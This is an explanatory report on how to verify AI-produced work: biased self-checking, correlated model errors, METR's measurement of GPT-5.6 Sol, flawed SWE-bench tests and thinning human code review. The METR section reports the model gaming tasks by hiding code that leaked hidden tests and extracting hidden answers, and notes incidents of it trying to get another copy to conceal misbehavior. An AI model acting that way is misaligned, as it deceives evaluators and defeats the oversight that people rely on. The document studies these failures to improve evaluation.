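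GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The comparison also makes the mixed pair look somewhat better than it should, because other runs gave totals as low as 44.7%. Some of the records for the original model are unverified, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand. Even in the best case, the two reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors, so a clean report from both would have been poor evidence that a document was sound. They also raised many false alarms. Under the instructions used in the comparison, only about 28% of the problems GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real.

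A model that checks its own answers may also be biased toward them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even in a fresh session that didn't reveal which model had answered.

A different model can have a milder form of the same bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. After allowing for accuracy, they found that each judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself. Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller model of its own family to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the smaller model's 41%.

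Agreement is stronger evidence if the second model does the work itself instead of approving an answer it has seen. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models from different families each solve a reasoning problem once, without seeing each other's answers, and found that agreement was a useful sign of correctness. Wrong answers tend to differ when there are many ways to be wrong, so two models that separately read $1,274.50 from a blurred bill are unlikely to have made the same random slip. They could still both have entered the total with tax when the manager wanted the total before tax, because that mistake comes from the instructions or a habit they share.

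Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right 98.4% of the time. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested AI tools that verify citations, also found that combining tools with similar tendencies adds little independent evidence.

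A person is more likely to make different mistakes from the model, but that helps only if she is good at the task. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether 136 members of the public and four AI models could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The photographs were of the kind people submit in disputes, including receipts and damaged goods. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other and largely uncorrelated with people's. On images from one of the best generators, the models caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes, while people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Unlike these participants, the manager can look at the original bill or ask the supplier.

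## Software agents whose work passes the tests

Software developers can check the outcome of every item, instead of a sample, with a test suite. This is a program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, and a computer can easily repeat it after every change. If the manager had an equivalent for invoices, she wouldn't have to choose which 50 to open, but she would still need to know how many of the faults it detects.

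### Passing by breaking the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, known as its time horizon. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

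| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task set can measure. The usual rule overstates the model's ability if some cheating went unnoticed, and understates it if the model could have solved, without cheating, some of the tasks it cheated on.

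Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Someone who saw only which runs had passed would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of every other model.

METR doesn't explain how it detected the cheating, but it had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. METR couldn't have detected the cheating from the final score, because a copied answer also passes the tests. Like the agent that made up bill amounts, the model used a faulty method to produce a result that looked right. Hiding the tests from the agent is a sensible precaution, but it didn't prevent the cheating in this case.

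METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see. A supervisor who finds less cheating in a later model can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at avoiding detection. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior, so a second copy may be a poor checker. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

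### Patches that maintainers would accept

An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce work that is unfit to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Tests that the agent can't see then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

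For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes become part of a project, reviewed 296 patches by agents. The maintainers came from three of these projects. The agents ran on five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests. They knew the patches had passed but didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

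The reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the code) years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that as the best score a patch writer could expect from these reviewers, so if they accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

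The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

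How much these reasons matter depends on how the code will be used. If the manager needs a script to run once, she can ignore bad style, so "half would be rejected" overstates how often the code fails to work. If other people have to maintain the code for years, bad style becomes technical debt, which tests aren't designed to find and which Schluntz thought nobody could assess without reading the code.

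The comparison with human patches isn't quite fair to the agents. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and the 47 human patches were the versions the projects had accepted. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and this favored the agents. A maintainer may also have recognized some of the old human patches.

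The time horizon also depends on how success is judged. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes if passing the tests counts as success, and about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to accept the patch. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the problems they didn't audit may also have flaws.

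In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so an agent that solved the problem with a function by another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One task was to make a single fix to a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three problems, so an agent that did exactly as asked would fail.

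Three experts independently vetted each problem when OpenAI created the benchmark, but they missed these flaws. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, explains that such tests are often too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

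METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing, where bad tests are more likely. A problem with a bad test can also receive many bad patches. But METR didn't choose its 27 problems at random, so its low rate isn't a reliable estimate for the benchmark either.

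Flawed tests can reveal that an agent is relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which they must have seen in training. A pass that the instructions can't explain is therefore a reason to check how the agent got it.

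A manager who automates her invoice checks can make the same mistakes. A check that requires a supplier's name to match the order exactly will reject "Mueller" where the order has "Müller". Investigating that false alarm wastes her time but does no lasting harm. Telling the agent to keep working until every check passes is worse, because the agent may change a correct entry to satisfy a faulty check.

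### A company that doubled its output

At a company, a code change usually has to pass human review as well as tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each developer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the code.

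The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of only about 1.5, because other things at the company were changing too.

The merge rate is described as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Quality could have held while output doubled, or reviewers could have missed more faults without enough of them being noticed later to raise the share of reverts.

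Human review became much thinner over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 pull requests for every 39 before, but the number of reviewers rose only by a factor of 1.5.

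### Whether quality held

The merge rate is weak evidence for either explanation. When a reviewer finds a fault, the author normally fixes it and the change is still merged, so a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same merge rate.

Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge, but a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it. The table uses invented numbers to show how the revert rate could stay the same while more faults remain in the code. In both cases, one change in ten contains a fault. In the middle column, reviewers catch 40% of the faults, and developers later revert a third of the faulty changes that got through. In the last column, reviewers catch 20%, and developers later revert a quarter of the faulty changes that got through.

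| | Before | More output, same checks | More output, weaker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 310 | 310 |
| Caught in review | 40 | 124 | 62 |
| Reverted later | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| Faults left in the code | 40 | 124 | 186 |
| Reverts per 100 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The company's figures can't distinguish between the last two columns. Even if each change and each review were as good as before, the company would have three times as many undiscovered faults, because it made three times as many changes.

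The weaker-checks explanation holds only if developers miss more faults after the merge as well as before it. That is plausible for quiet faults, such as billing code that ignores refunds, because fewer people have read the code and so fewer might notice the mistake. It is less plausible for faults that crash the product, because customers will complain even if reviewers barely read the code.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to fix AI-written changes, as would be expected if those changes were more often faulty. Within seven days of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem simply to have been busier. The comparison would have missed faults that took longer than two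 weeks to appear or that someone else fixed.

Pull requests with the AI label were also about 7 points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. This doesn't show how often AI-labeled changes were later undone.

One result fits the pessimistic explanation better. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports. AI tools also write more consistent titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to count.

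AI reviewers may have replaced some of the lost human attention, but the study doesn't measure how many faults they caught. In Song's experiment, even two different models together missed many of the planted errors.

A sharp rise in obvious failures is unlikely. Quiet faults remain an open question, and He and colleagues say that merges, reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects and long-term costs. The company could find out by drawing a random sample of merged changes from before and after the mandate and having experienced developers review them closely without knowing the dates.

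### What reviewers say they look for

Reviewers who can't examine every change closely need cues to decide where to look. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries what influences their initial trust in a pull request. The table gives the share who chose each cue. The "prompter" is the person who gave the AI its instructions.

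| Cue | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | Not offered |
| Author's or prompter's familiarity with that part of the code | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Prompter's expertise | Not offered | 57.5% |
| Reputation of the AI tool | Not offered | 32.3% |
| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |

Reviewers still judge the person when they can. That is reasonable if the prompter planned the work and checked the result, but her expertise is weak evidence of the quality of code she never read. The Arizona owner made a similar mistake when she relied on a specialist's credentials.

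The respondents also said they were stricter with AI. For human-written changes, 41.0% said that tests covering the risky behavior most often convinced them to approve. Only 23.8% said so for AI-written changes. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28.5% for human-written changes and 55.2% for AI-written ones. When part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had.

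### What reviewers do

Actual reviews look less strict. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from GitHub, a site where developers share code, received no review. The reviews that did take place came mostly from AI agents, and people often told the agent what to do next instead of evaluating the change themselves.

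But other results suggest that people review agents' code more. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026), agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones, but those from four of five agents drew more comments on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. These findings can all be true if reviewers approve many changes with little scrutiny and spend a long time on a few.

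Reviewers may also be reading less of the code they review, whether or not AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of AI developers and found that human review comments per thousand lines had fallen for changes with and without traces of AI. AI-written changes typically had a lower review rate, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

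Reviewers seem to choose which changes to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. In these projects, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the unreviewed share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The researchers suggest that reviewers save their attention for changes that seem riskier.

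Skipping review of the tests is questionable, though. A faulty test can't break the product directly, but it can let faulty code pass from then on. If an agent writes both the code and the tests and people review neither, the agent's misunderstanding of the task may appear in both, and the faulty code will pass. Some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey complained of superficial AI-written tests.

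Inexperience is one of the better cues to human error, but when contributors use AI, it may even lead to less scrutiny. In the projects that *On Autopilot* (2026) studied, people with little stake in the code waited longer for approval than core members when they worked without AI, but got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, when they worked with it. Overall, no one but the contributor reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged changes made with AI. People with little stake may have used AI for simpler changes, which could justify the lighter review.

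Reviewers also approve agents' work more readily as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Over time, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. The researchers interpret this as habit under a growing workload. Reviewers might instead have learned correctly that most of these changes were fine, and approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

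### Whether the cues predict defects

Most of these studies measure what reviewers say or approve, not whether the code was faulty. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, comes closer to measuring faults because the researchers knew which changes were correct. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labeled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex.

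This is a problem for any reviewer who checks complex changes because they seem risky. Suppose 10% of simple changes are faulty and she recognizes 60% of the faults, while 20% of complex changes are faulty and she recognizes 30%. She finds six faults in every hundred changes of either kind, so her results would suggest that complexity makes no difference. But she misses four faults in every hundred simple changes and fourteen in every hundred complex ones.

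Some evidence suggests that larger changes by agents are more likely to contain faults. Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and these tasks probably tend to need larger changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which larger changes by agents were merged less often. Merge rates are an imperfect measure of faults, though, because reviewers who distrust large changes will reject more of them even if they contain no more faults.

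Tidy style seems to be a poor sign that code is correct. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches only for their style, so untidy code can work. Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29% said that the code can look convincing while hiding errors. That figure reflects impressions rather than measured errors, and tidy code could still contain fewer faults on average. Tidy code from a human may be a sign of care, but a language model can produce it without checking anything.

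A company could test these cues on its own code by recording the size, type and author of each change and whether anyone later traced a fault to it. It would have to examine some changes at random, because reviewers who search mainly in large changes will find most faults there.
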